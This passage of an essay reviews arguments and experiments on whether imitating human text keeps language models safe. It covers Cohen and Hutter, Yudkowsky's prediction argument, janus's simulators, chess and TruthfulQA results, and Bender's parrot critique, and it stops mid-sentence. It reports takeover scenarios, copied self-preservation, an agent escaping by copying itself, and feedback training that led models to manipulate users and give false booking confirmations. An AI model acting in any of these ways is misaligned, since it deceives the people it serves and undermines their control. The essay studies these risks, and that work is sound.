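*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares pretraining with learning to predict what a camera will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including the people who write web pages and the software that collects and filters them. The model can't only represent one author at a time, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. A prompt acts as evidence that a certain text has appeared, and the model predicts what would come next in a world where that text exists. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that a language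 model might instead be something else, such as a loose collection of heuristics or an agent that hides its goals. They considered pretraining relatively unlikely to produce such an agent, and hoped that tools for inspecting a model's internals would settle which kind of system it is.

These researchers proposed having the model predict the most useful things people would write. For example, a prompt could describe a researcher starting a project on AI safety, and the model would predict the results a year later. They called it highly unsafe to have a powerful model predict an AI system's output, as a chatbot format does, because the predicted system might be unsafe.

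Hubinger and colleagues tried prompts of this kind on a version of GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, a reference to an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. Neither text contained one, and the researchers concede that they couldn't tell whether the second was the model's best attempt. The trial shows that a prompt can change what kind of document a model predicts, but not that it can get better research out of the model.

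Christiano's copycat was supposed to be unable to outdo its user, whereas Hubinger and colleagues allow that a predictor could have superhuman abilities. Those abilities won't show up in its text if it is predicting people who lack them. Hubinger and colleagues aimed for work at or slightly above human level, and one way to get it would be to ask for research from the future. They suspected that the models of the time treated text dated in the future as fiction. A better model might treat the date as real and predict that an AI system wrote the research. Asking for an extraordinary result from the present carries a similar risk, since the model may predict that a hostile AI is more likely than a human to have written it.

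The move to web text did the most to weaken the premise that the demonstrator was well chosen. Cohen could decide who lived in his house, but the web's writers include fraudsters, propagandists and novelists who write convincing murderers. Christiano promised that a system would never do anything its user wouldn't do. The equivalent promise for a model of the web is that it will write only what someone online would write, which rules out far less. If one writer in ten thousand would respond to a certain request with sabotage, a model that samples faithfully from all of them would do so about a hundred times in a million answers.

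The prompt then has to determine which demonstrator the model imitates. In the ten-writer example, one technical phrase made an expert's answer much more likely. A prompt could also make a careful or malicious writer's answer more likely, so the safety of the output depends on whoever writes the prompt.

The people who wrote the web's text also never acted through the machine. Hugh sees the machine's situation and can slow down if it can't keep up with him, but someone writing a blog post doesn't adjust it for a future model. Some of the web's text now comes from language models, so a newer model may be imitating older ones as well as people.

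The meaning of "human level" is less clear when a model imitates everyone who writes online rather than one person. Such a model can draw on a chemist's knowledge in one passage and a lawyer's in the next, so it would have a wider range than any individual, even if it never surpassed the best chemists in chemistry.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, an alignment company in London, wanted AI systems limited to human-level ability but did not trust large-scale pretraining to provide that limit. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A program that matched a human player by searching millions of positions would not qualify, since it could play well above human level on a faster computer. Conjecture argues that developers need to understand how a system reaches its answers to predict the limits of its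 abilities.

Under the proposal, developers would reproduce the steps of human reasoning in ordinary software or neural networks, and keep track of any part whose workings they didn't understand. They would not simulate the brain's neurons. As a test, they should be able to replace the people in an organization with emulations without greatly changing how it behaves. Conjecture bases its case for safety on societies' long experience of managing people through laws and other institutions. It does not claim that people are inherently safe, and it warns that a malicious user could still do great damage.

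Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) states that large language models use logic "entirely different from how humans think". If this is right, the models resemble people only in what they write, which is not enough to support the safety argument. Conjecture proposes using them sparingly, as components in a process that people can read and correct. The proposal is hard to assess because the company withheld most of the technical details and neither text reports an experiment. Conjecture continued in this direction with a roadmap for "cognitive software" in December 2024.

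Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, were more optimistic about using language models for cognitive emulation. They argued that these models already simulate human cognitive functions and could be its foundation. But they expected even a successful emulation to have superhuman abilities and perhaps to outcompete people, and they described it as a potentially worthy successor to humanity. Their version therefore lacks the limit on abilities that Conjecture was trying to secure.

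### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Cohen still defends the argument, now with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitation learner should imitate people well.

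Nobody has taken total control partly because nobody has been able to, so we can't tell from human conduct so far what people would do if they could. The point about extinction is more convincing, but an imitator might still seize power and keep people alive.

Cohen and Hutter also reply to six arguments that imitation could be catastrophic. One reply shows that they still rely on the assumption that an imitator won't exceed human ability. The writer Gwern Branwen had imagined a model that comes to treat its own output as the story of a superintelligent machine, and acts out the ending in which the machine takes over. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model would be imitating a human author, who wouldn't know how to take over the world, so a plan in such a story would not work in reality.

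These researchers' conclusion applies only to systems trained to imitate. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term a serious danger, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same restrictions on imitation learners.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2025) classify all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model, so the argument that imitators are safe does not directly cover the chatbots people use. They show that even if the predictive model is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person, the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent.

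Aboulalaâ's formula, which multiplies an action's old probability by exp(*r*/*β*), helps to explain the problem. If the imitator gives an action a probability of one in a million, and the action's reward is 20 points higher than that of every alternative, training with *β* at 1 raises its probability to about 99.8%. An imitator that is unsure what a person would do in a strange situation may give many bad actions a probability of around one in a million.

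If Marks and colleagues are right that later training mostly refines a character learned from human writing, the model may keep some of that character's human behavior. This would not restore the human limit on the model's abilities, because a character can behave like a person and still have abilities that no person has.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator. Their alternative rule is "Don't do anything I mightn't do", and it relies on a system that asks a person for help whenever it is uncertain what that person would do. They can prove limits on how such a system behaves, but running it in full is computationally intractable, so any working version would need approximations.

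## Why did other alignment researchers deny that imitation makes a model safe?

Several alignment researchers thought imitation would not limit a model to human-level ability, because predicting human writing may require abilities that the writers lacked. Others thought even a faithful copy of people would be dangerous, since people believe false things and protect their own interests.

### Harder to predict than to write

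Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, disputed the idea that predicting human text limits a model to human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short post about OpenAI's series of language models, he asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He thinks the task keeps getting harder past the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

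His main example is a list that probably exists somewhere on the web, in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the two primes. To write a line, a person only has to pick two primes, such as 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". But a language model predicts text from left to right, so it gets 8633 first and has to predict 89. That requires factoring, which is much harder than multiplying. For primes with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

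The training loss reflects this difference. Suppose each number is a single token, and a model can predict only that the first prime has two digits. The best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, which gives a loss of about 3.0. A model that can factor gets a loss close to zero. Training therefore favors a model that factors well, even though the person who wrote the list never factored anything. But if the list gave the primes first, predicting it would take no more skill than writing it.

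Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. Scientists learn what to write in a paper's results section by running the experiment, but a model has to predict what they found. A news story may report something nobody expected. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a person will make requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone less clever than she is. If she guesses her character's errors correctly, she will make them on stage, but this does not make her equally prone to error. He concludes that a GPT's task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained on it came to think as humans do.

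A commenter replied that the comparison was confused, because human brains are also trained partly on prediction, constantly predicting sensory input. Predicting the signals from a human retina perfectly is about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, since either would require understanding practically everything there is to understand. At a lower standard, which task is harder depends on where one sets the standard. GPT-4 predicts web text more accurately than a person could, but it would fail at much of what a person does.

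Yudkowsky agreed that the broad comparison would be false and said he hadn't meant it. He was answering people who reasoned that a system trained to imitate human text could not become smarter than the people who wrote it, because it would have no use for abilities that humans lack. Another reader later complained that Yudkowsky made a broad claim in the post and defended only this narrow one. The complaint is fair, given the post's title and last line, but the narrow claim is correct, because the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

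Rewarding a model for an ability does not guarantee that the model will acquire it. Yudkowsky himself writes that GPTs obviously won't manage the list in his example when the primes are large. Several commenters doubted that real networks could ever predict well enough for the argument to matter. Lists of primes are also a tiny part of the training text, so a model can lower its average loss much more by getting better at ordinary prose.

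The best reply on safety is that a superhuman predictor of human text would still write human text. One commenter pointed out that if a model wrote something that manipulated people into giving it control of the world, that would be a prediction error, since none of the people it was predicting would have written it. Hubinger and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they hoped to use a very capable predictor without bringing out its superhuman abilities. Yudkowsky's example of the actress partly supports this reasoning, because she does make her character's mistakes.

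His argument therefore removes the human limit on what a model can work out, but not on what it writes while it is only predicting people. Later training can remove the limit on its writing too. If developers reward a model for correct factors, training no longer favors repeating the mistakes of the people it learned from. The reader who criticized the post's broad claim argued that by 2024 the abilities of a model trained only on human text no longer mattered much in practice, because developers were also using reinforcement learning and text written by other models.

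### Speakers nobody has met

In 2022 the pseudonymous alignment researcher janus proposed calling language models simulators. A simulator can produce many different speakers or characters without being any one of them. janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it. Nobody would take the second student's failure as evidence of a limit in the laws of physics. Similarly, when a model gives a wrong answer, the character it was producing got the answer wrong, and a different prompt may produce a character who gets it right. A test that uses one prompt therefore doesn't show the most a model can do.

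janus had Christiano's idea of mimicry in mind, among others, and thought it described language models badly. Mimicry suggests a copy of some particular demonstrator, but most of the prompts people type have never appeared in any training text. Because words combine freely, a prompt can describe a person and a situation nobody has written about, and the model will continue from there. janus gives the example of a smuggler who has to move radioactive material across several guarded borders. The model will plan the bribes and the visas, although no such journey is on record. In principle, janus argues, a predictor can produce characters with any goals at all, and they can be as competent as the model's own power allows.

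This makes it even harder to guarantee good behavior by choosing good demonstrators. A developer could remove every text by a criminal and still have a model that can write as one, because novelists, journalists and judges all describe crime. A prompt can also ask for a speaker who never existed, such as a machine far more intelligent than any human. Cohen and Hutter think such a character could know no more than its human author, but janus disagrees. On the simulator view, a model can learn from patterns across all of its training text, so what it can learn isn't limited to what the most capable single writer knew.

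janus also gave the best argument for thinking simulators safer than other kinds of AI. In pretraining, the loss judges each prediction on its own and never considers what happens afterwards. The model's output isn't used for anything during this stage, so the model can't lower its loss by influencing events or by making future text easier to predict. Its characters may have goals, but they disappear when the scene changes, and the model will produce their enemies just as readily. If this is right, any danger comes from particular characters and from the people who ask for them.

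*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* questions part of the claim that imitation makes a model safe. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. People learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training text for the next model. If the next model has or discovers the same way of producing the explanation, training will reinforce it. Over many rounds, training could favor whatever computations are best at making the world's writing more like their own output, even without reinforcement learning.

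The example is hypothetical, and spreading a good explanation of a formula is harmless, but the example shows a gap in janus's argument. Even if pretraining doesn't reward a model for its effects on the world within a single training run, it can do so over a series of runs when each model learns from text that earlier models influenced.

### Outplaying the teachers

Researchers can test whether a model can outperform everyone it imitates, and chess is convenient for this because players have ratings. For *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues used games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three models, each on games by players rated no higher than a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were small, with 50 million parameters, and learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They were not given a board,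 a rulebook or players' ratings.

Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500. (Elsewhere the paper puts the first one at about 1450.) The first model was trained only on games by players rated 1000 or lower, so it surpassed them by several hundred points. The third model did not exceed its limit of 1500.

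The advantage came from low temperature, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a model perfectly copies *k* players who contribute equally to every position, and *R*₁ to *R*ₖ are their average results. At a temperature of 1 the model plays each player's moves equally often, so its own average is

$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_k}{k} \le \max(R_1, \dots, R_k)$$

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so in this setting a model provably can't exceed human level while it imitates exactly. Lowering the temperature makes the model depart from exact imitation by replacing the average with something closer to a majority vote, which one weak player's blunder will rarely win.

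The games fit this explanation. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%. But the gains were concentrated in a few positions, where they could be more than five percentage points. The model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

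The vote also works only if the voters disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that players in the higher-rated data varied less in their moves, at least in positions common enough to measure. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a randomly erring player rated 2000. This hypothesis would explain why the third model gained nothing.

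Anyone who believes in the ceiling can fairly reply that the experiment shows only that a model made fewer mistakes than weak players. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not, and they warn against citing it as a sign of approaching superintelligence. The Stockfish level they rated highest, at about 2140, was far stronger than any of their models.

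*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when people make the same mistakes, as with the seven writers who shared an error, a copier can still outperform the people it copies if they write mostly about what they know.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and for a cryptographer the figures are reversed. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both subjects, a perfect copy at a temperature of 1 also scores 60%. But if the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text and the cryptographer 90% of the text on cryptography, the copy is right on either subject with a probability of

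$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$$

It beats both of them by 24 points without lowering the temperature. The theorem about averages doesn't apply, because the two no longer contribute equally to every question. Unequal contributions could also help in the ten-writer case. If each of the three experts wrote about the subject five times as often as each of the other seven, right answers would outnumber wrong ones by 15 to 7.

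To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have already been trained on them. They then created simulated experts who each knew part of the network and held false beliefs about the rest, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, and whose errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This was possible because about 20 experts give the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, however, the model did little better than a single expert.

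When the experts specialized and there were enough of them, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This result depended on the experts mostly keeping to subjects they knew. Even in the version where they strayed most, they mentioned a fact from a subject they knew nothing about only a fifth as often as one from a subject they had mastered, and many people online are less careful than that.

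The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. A question might ask for the country where a person's employer is based, when one expert knows who the employer is and another knows which country it is in. A larger model, with about a billion parameters, got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on common answers. Rewording the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60%.

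This last experiment gives janus's view some support, since no single expert knew the answers and the model had to combine facts to reach them. That is still a long way from discovering something new. The facts were all in the training text, the questions took two steps, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. The chess games and the invented facts refute the claim that a copier can never do better than its best source, but they give much less reason to expect a copier to go far beyond what its sources collectively know.

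### Copying people's mistakes

The other criticism applies even if a model never exceeds the people it imitates. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because people often say it, which makes it likely in the training text. Not all errors are of this kind. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14,812 instead of 152,643, an answer nobody had taught it. A model that predicted its training text better would be less likely to make that mistake, but it should be more likely to repeat a popular myth.

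The test consists of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 of the same kind without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false. "No comment" therefore passes, so they also recorded whether answers were informative.

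The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% against 87%. The human score comes from one person who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet, so it is weak evidence of what people believe from memory. The models' scores are also lower than they would be on ordinary questions, since Lin and colleagues chose many of these because GPT-3 failed them.

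Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. One of the questions was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer was "You smash a mirror." A larger model's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest model's was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

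Lin and colleagues tested whether the larger models did worse because of how the questions were worded. They changed one to three words in each question to make simple trivia questions with the same form, and larger models did better on these. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. The models always gave their most likely answer, which can exaggerate a common error, as it did with the ten writers. However, the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that directly compared the probabilities of true and false answers, so this can't fully explain the result.

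A model that repeats a myth for one prompt may tell the truth for another, and prompts did change how truthful GPT-3 was. But they had no significant effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness seems to have made the model more cautious but not more knowledgeable. A stronger reply is that developers don't have to stop at imitation. Lin and colleagues recommended training models to do something other than copy web text, for example by using human feedback. In an appendix, they report that several newer models with added mechanisms, including one that searched the web, did better but still much worse than the human.

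These scores are all for models from 2021 or earlier and can't be applied to current chatbots, which have had the kind of further training that Lin and colleagues recommended. A high score would also mean less today, because the questions and reference answers have been public for five years and a model may have learned them in pretraining.

If further training does correct imitative falsehoods, it also undermines the hope that imitation would keep models safe, which depended on not rewarding models for results after they had learned to copy people. Developers who want a model to tell the truth where people usually fail to must add such rewards or something similar, or at least choose better demonstrators.

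This is the objection closest to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Lin and colleagues cite when they compare imitative falsehoods to prejudiced language. An insult may be more likely in the training text than a polite alternative, just as a myth may be more likely than the truth. In both cases the model does what its training rewards, and the fault lies in training it to copy this text. Bender and colleagues had also warned that collecting more web text would not correct its biases, and *TruthfulQA* adds a measured case in which larger models did worse. Neither argument depends on the model having goals or being smarter than a person.

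### Copying people's drives

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, extends the objection from what people believe to what they want. Bengio and his co-authors worry about companies' efforts to build AI agents that can plan and act across almost every task people do. They argue that human-like agency in such systems could reproduce and even amplify harmful human tendencies, such as deceiving others and behaving immorally to advance one's own interests. They write that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be a serious danger in an agent with superhuman abilities.

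A system can easily acquire a survival instinct by imitating people, or at least come to behave as if it had one. Nearly everyone who writes wants to go on living, and stories are full of characters who fight to survive, so a model that predicts what a person would do when threatened will often predict resistance. Resistance is normal in a person and usually harmless, because one person can't do much to stop everyone else. It would be more dangerous in a system that is hard to switch off and can act in thousands of places at once. The objection therefore accepts that the model is a good copy of a person, but it applies only if the ceiling on the model's ability has failed, or if the copies have the numbers and speed that Cohen wanted.

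The worry that a model would copy people's wish to live can be partly answered, because a faithful copy would also include their restraint, and most people would not kill strangers to avoid dying. Cohen and Hutter make a version of this argument when they say that very few people would accept human extinction. janus's description of short-lived characters is also somewhat reassuring, since a character who begs not to be switched off may be gone by the next prompt. But it is less reassuring for an agent that keeps one character for weeks and has access to real tools. If such an agent copies itself to another computer because a person in its position would have wanted to escape, it makes little practical difference whether the wish was real.

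Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world and give probabilities for its answers, without pursuing goals of its own. It could also serve as a check on the actions of other systems. They don't object to prediction as such. The system would still need to predict what selfish or frightened people do, but its developers would not train it to act like them.

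## Why was imitating people a danger to one side and a safeguard to the other?

Bender and colleagues warned that systems which mimic people could do extreme harm. Christiano and Cohen hoped that a system which mimicked people would do nothing a decent person wouldn't do. The two positions rest on different assumptions:

| Question | The warning about parrots | The hope for safe imitation |
|---|---|---|
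| What does the system imitate? | Sequences of words | What a person would do in the same situation |
| Which people does it imitate? | Whoever wrote the web text that developers collected | A careful person or group whom the developers chose |
| What is the alternative? | A smaller, documented model, or no model | A powerful system that looks for the best way to reach a goal |
| Who could be harmed, and when? | Mostly marginalized people, as soon as companies deploy it | Everyone, once AI is much more capable |
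| Who answers for what it does? | Often nobody | Its operators, who would stay in control |

The two sides really do disagree about what a model imitates. If a model only joins word sequences by probability, the argument that imitation makes it safe fails, because the model could reproduce a careful writer's phrases without her caution. But "stochastic parrot" would be a poor description of a model that reliably did what a careful person would do in situations nobody had written about.

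Lakel (2025) gives another answer in *From LLM to LDM*, arguing that models learn discourse, meaning the genres, arguments and social positions that govern who can say what. On this view, a model that works as intended can still do harm by reproducing some groups' positions and suppressing others'. Lakel argues that the parrot thesis prevents people from asking whose positions these are. But Bender and colleagues asked much the same question when they traced whose writing reaches the training text. Their concern about bias doesn't depend on whether a model learns word sequences or something richer.

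Both sides favor choosing whom a model imitates, but for different reasons. Bender and colleagues want developers to decide what goes into the training text, instead of collecting everything and trying to remove the worst. They want to include people whom the web leaves out, and their 2021 paper suggests learning from movements to decolonize education, which turned to oral histories because written texts overrepresent colonial views. Cohen wanted demonstrators who could be trusted with power. These aims conflict, because a group that represents everyone is too large to vet and will include some people who shouldn't have power.

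A reader of Cohen and Hutter objected that imitation could be very dangerous if the people being imitated wanted others dead, as some religious extremists and racists do. Another reader replied that such groups could not afford to train the most capable models, and that the leading models imitate most humans, who do not want extinction. But these models learn from people who write online, who are not a fair sample of humanity. A malicious user can also bring out a malicious character with a prompt, no matter who trained the model.

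Much of the remaining conflict comes from the alternatives each side has in mind. Cohen and Hutter compare imitators with agents trained to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Their claim covers only human extinction, so a model could discriminate against people without contradicting it. Bender and colleagues ask whether anyone needs larger language models at all, and are concerned with harms that fall mainly on people who are already badly treated.

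"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues in a footnote that developers can steer a model towards a style or topic without giving it communicative intent. It suggests that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. The user is the obvious person to hold responsible for Christiano's copycat, since it does what that user would do. A model of the web imitates millions of writers, none of whom is an obvious person to hold responsible, so the company that offers it has to take responsibility.

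### The bright line

The 2021 paper ends with a warning about applications that "aim to believably mimic humans". It calls work on synthetic human behavior "a bright line in ethical AI development". Although a bright line is usually a rule without exceptions, the rest of the passage is closer to a demand for study before building than to a ban. Bender and colleagues write that researchers need to understand and model the effects of such work to block foreseeable harm. They call for scholarship on its benefits as well as its risks, and for tasks concrete enough that the affected communities can help design them.

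Cohen and Hutter argue that training an advanced imitator directs powerful optimization at a safe target, "indistinguishability from humans". Christiano's proposal for repairing imitation similarly trained a system until a judge could not tell its results from a person's. But Bender and colleagues consider a reader who can't tell the difference most at risk, because she will assume that someone meant the words and will stand by them.

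Both sides can be right, because resembling people has two effects. A system that acts as a person would act may be less likely to do something monstrous, but it can also mislead people about who is speaking. An exact imitator would do so even if everyone it copied were honest. If a user asked whether it was human, it would say yes, because everyone it learned from would truthfully say yes.

Developers therefore have to depart from exact imitation, or record people who answer as the machine should. Christiano's Hugh would answer this way because he tries to pass for the machine while performing his task. A system could also copy a careful person's decisions but state plainly that it is software and name the company responsible for it. That would address part of the concern raised in the 2021 paper and keep most of what the safety argument depends on.

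### A medical assistant trained on web text

Suppose a company trains a language model on web text and offers it to the public for medical advice, with no further training. A user reports a sudden, very severe headache, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. In online replies to such messages, suppose 60% recommend rest and 40% recommend emergency care. If the model reproduces these replies in the same proportions, 40% of users who report this symptom will get advice to seek emergency care.

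If the 40% is an average of 50% for men and 30% for women, an exact copy also gives women worse advice, even if no one intends it. Some evidence suggests that real models have similar problems. *Same child, different risk* cites work by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race and medicine. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger test by Omar and colleagues. They gave nine models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the patient's social or demographic description. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for other groups. These results don't show how much of the bias came from copying web text and how much from later training.

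An alignment researcher could accept all this and still prefer the imitator to some alternatives. Suppose the company rewards the model for users' ratings, and users prefer to be told that rest is enough. With a reward of +1 for recommending rest, −1 for recommending emergency care and *β* at 1, Aboulalaâ's formula lowers the share of users sent to the hospital from the imitator's 40% to about 8%. If doctors gave the ratings and preferred emergency care, the same formula would raise it to about 83%. The imitator is safer than the model trained to please users, but it is much less safe than the one trained on doctors' judgements and gives most of these users advice that could kill them.

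*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows that training on ratings can have this kind of effect. In therapy-style chats, simulated users wanted to do something harmful and rewarded the model for supporting them. The model learned to encourage the behavior and leave out its bad consequences. The experimenters made every user's feedback exploitable in this part of the study, so the results show what such training can do but not how often it does so with real users.

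Even a model that can produce the right answer may not help the person asking. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge. When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group, and were no better than that group at choosing where to seek care.

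Part of the problem was that users left out important information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. But the models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a brain bleed, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", the kind of trust Bender and colleagues had worried about. The study can't settle how an imitator or a current chatbot would do with patients, because the models dated from 2024 and had training beyond imitation, and the participants were not really ill.

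Before ChatGPT was released, Bender searched the web for medical help for a friend and passed on a phone number from one of the short extracts at the top of the results. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) reports that the friend's medical plan was not compatible, and that after a long wait they reached a nurse who couldn't help. Bender remarked that a person might have said they needed to know more before answering. Her complaint is that the search engine behaved too little like a person; a faithful copy of a good receptionist would have asked about the plan.

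A better imitation would not answer Bender's other objections. Shah and Bender (2022) argue in *Situating Search* that reducing people's interactions with a search system can make it harder for them to check information and to learn how to judge it. In a later social media thread, Bender writes that chatbots would be a terrible way to get information even if they were reliably right, because a single answer stops users from refining the question and comparing sources. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) add in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer can accurately reflect its source documents and still give a patient a very different impression than the documents would.

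The objection to single answers seems too strong for urgent cases. A person with a sudden headache needs to get to a hospital more than she needs to compare websites. People reasonably accept a single answer from an emergency doctor because the doctor is trained and accountable for mistakes. A company that offered the same service without accepting that responsibility would not have earned the same trust.

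### Where the conclusions conflict

The two sides' conclusions about this assistant would mostly be compatible. It may be very unlikely to plot against anyone and safer than a model trained to please its users, but still treat some patients unjustly and mislead others about who is advising them.

The two sides disagree about how closely a medical assistant should resemble a person. In the safety argument, a closer copy of a careful doctor is better because the assistant can behave unexpectedly where it differs from the doctor. But according to the 2021 paper, the closer the copy, the harder it is for patients to remember that no doctor is there. The sides disagree most about the assistant's tone and how it describes itself, and less about medical decisions, where both would want it to do what a good doctor does.

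They also differ over when to release the assistant. It is safer than an optimizer, but that doesn't justify offering it to patients if a list of links to hospital websites would serve them better. Cohen and Hutter worry that combining restrictions on dangerous planning agents with burdensome rules for safer systems would stall the restrictions. But a health regulator can require tests of any software that gives medical advice, however its developers trained it, while a separate law deals with planning agents. Legislators would have to divide their time between the two policies, but the policies are compatible.

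### Does a lack of intent make a system harmless?

On the parrot description, a system without intentions can still be dangerous. Bender and colleagues describe several harms that arise "without malicious intent", and they think machine text is dangerous partly because readers look for an intention that isn't there. A patient with a brain bleed who follows a model's advice to lie down in a dark room is in danger whether or not the model intended harm.

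The inference also depends on confusing communicative intent with pursuing a goal. A chess program doesn't mean anything by its moves, yet it keeps finding ways to win as its opponent tries to stop it. A language model can behave similarly if training rewards it for results. In another test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a model helped simulated users with bookings. Users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned an error, and training on those ratings led to deceptive answers. A person who believes a false confirmation can miss a flight even if the model didn't mean to deceive anyone.

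It is more reasonable to draw the narrower inference that a system with no lasting goals is less likely to work around attempts to correct it. But that conclusion needs evidence of how the system behaves when people try to correct it, and the absence of communicative intent is not such evidence.

### Does acting like a person make a system safe?

The opposite inference is that a system is safe because it behaves like a human. One problem is that similar behavior can come from different processes. Krueger, who wrote *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, debated this with Cohen in the replies to *Just Imitate Humans?*. Krueger thought that a system imitating human decisions might learn superhuman planning, since unlimited planning may be simpler to represent than planning with human limits. Cohen answered that a good predictor would quickly reject the hypothesis of unlimited planning, because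 a person who planned that powerfully would have done dangerous things that don't appear in the records.

Krueger called this a very good argument but was not sure it was decisive. Neural networks often seem to learn a general idea before its exceptions, so a system could go through a dangerous period when it had learned to plan but not to plan "like a human, warts and all". More training might fix this for situations in the records, but not for ones that the people in Cohen's house never faced.

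Cohen also argued that small errors in copying human values would not be catastrophic, since complete indifference to human life would be a very large error. This is a plausible reply to fears of extinction, but it is less reassuring for a patient, who can die because of a small error.

People are safe only partly because of how they behave. Doctors also have licenses, colleagues who notice their mistakes, and patients who can go elsewhere. If two doctors each miss a diagnosis 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it in 1% of cases. If two copies of a model have the same 10% miss rate but always miss the same cases, both will miss it in 10% of cases, so asking the second copy doesn't help the patient, even if both copies sound like doctors.

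## Do models only recombine the text they were trained on?

A medical AI assistant's ability to help a patient unlike any in its training text depends on what the model learned from that text. If it learned only which word sequences tend to go together, it can only recombine familiar pieces. The safety argument requires the model to have learned something closer to how a doctor decides. Researchers have looked for evidence by extracting training text from models, studying models of board games and city streets, and inventing languages in which familiar word patterns give the wrong answer.

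### Copying whole books

The most literal way a model can reuse its training text is to repeat it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that both sides in copyright lawsuits describe this too simply. Authors tend to say that models store copies of their books, while companies say that models contain only statistical correlations. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training.

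They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters along and did it again, about 27,000 times for a book the length of *The Great Gatsby*. The probability of the whole continuation is a product of 50 numbers:

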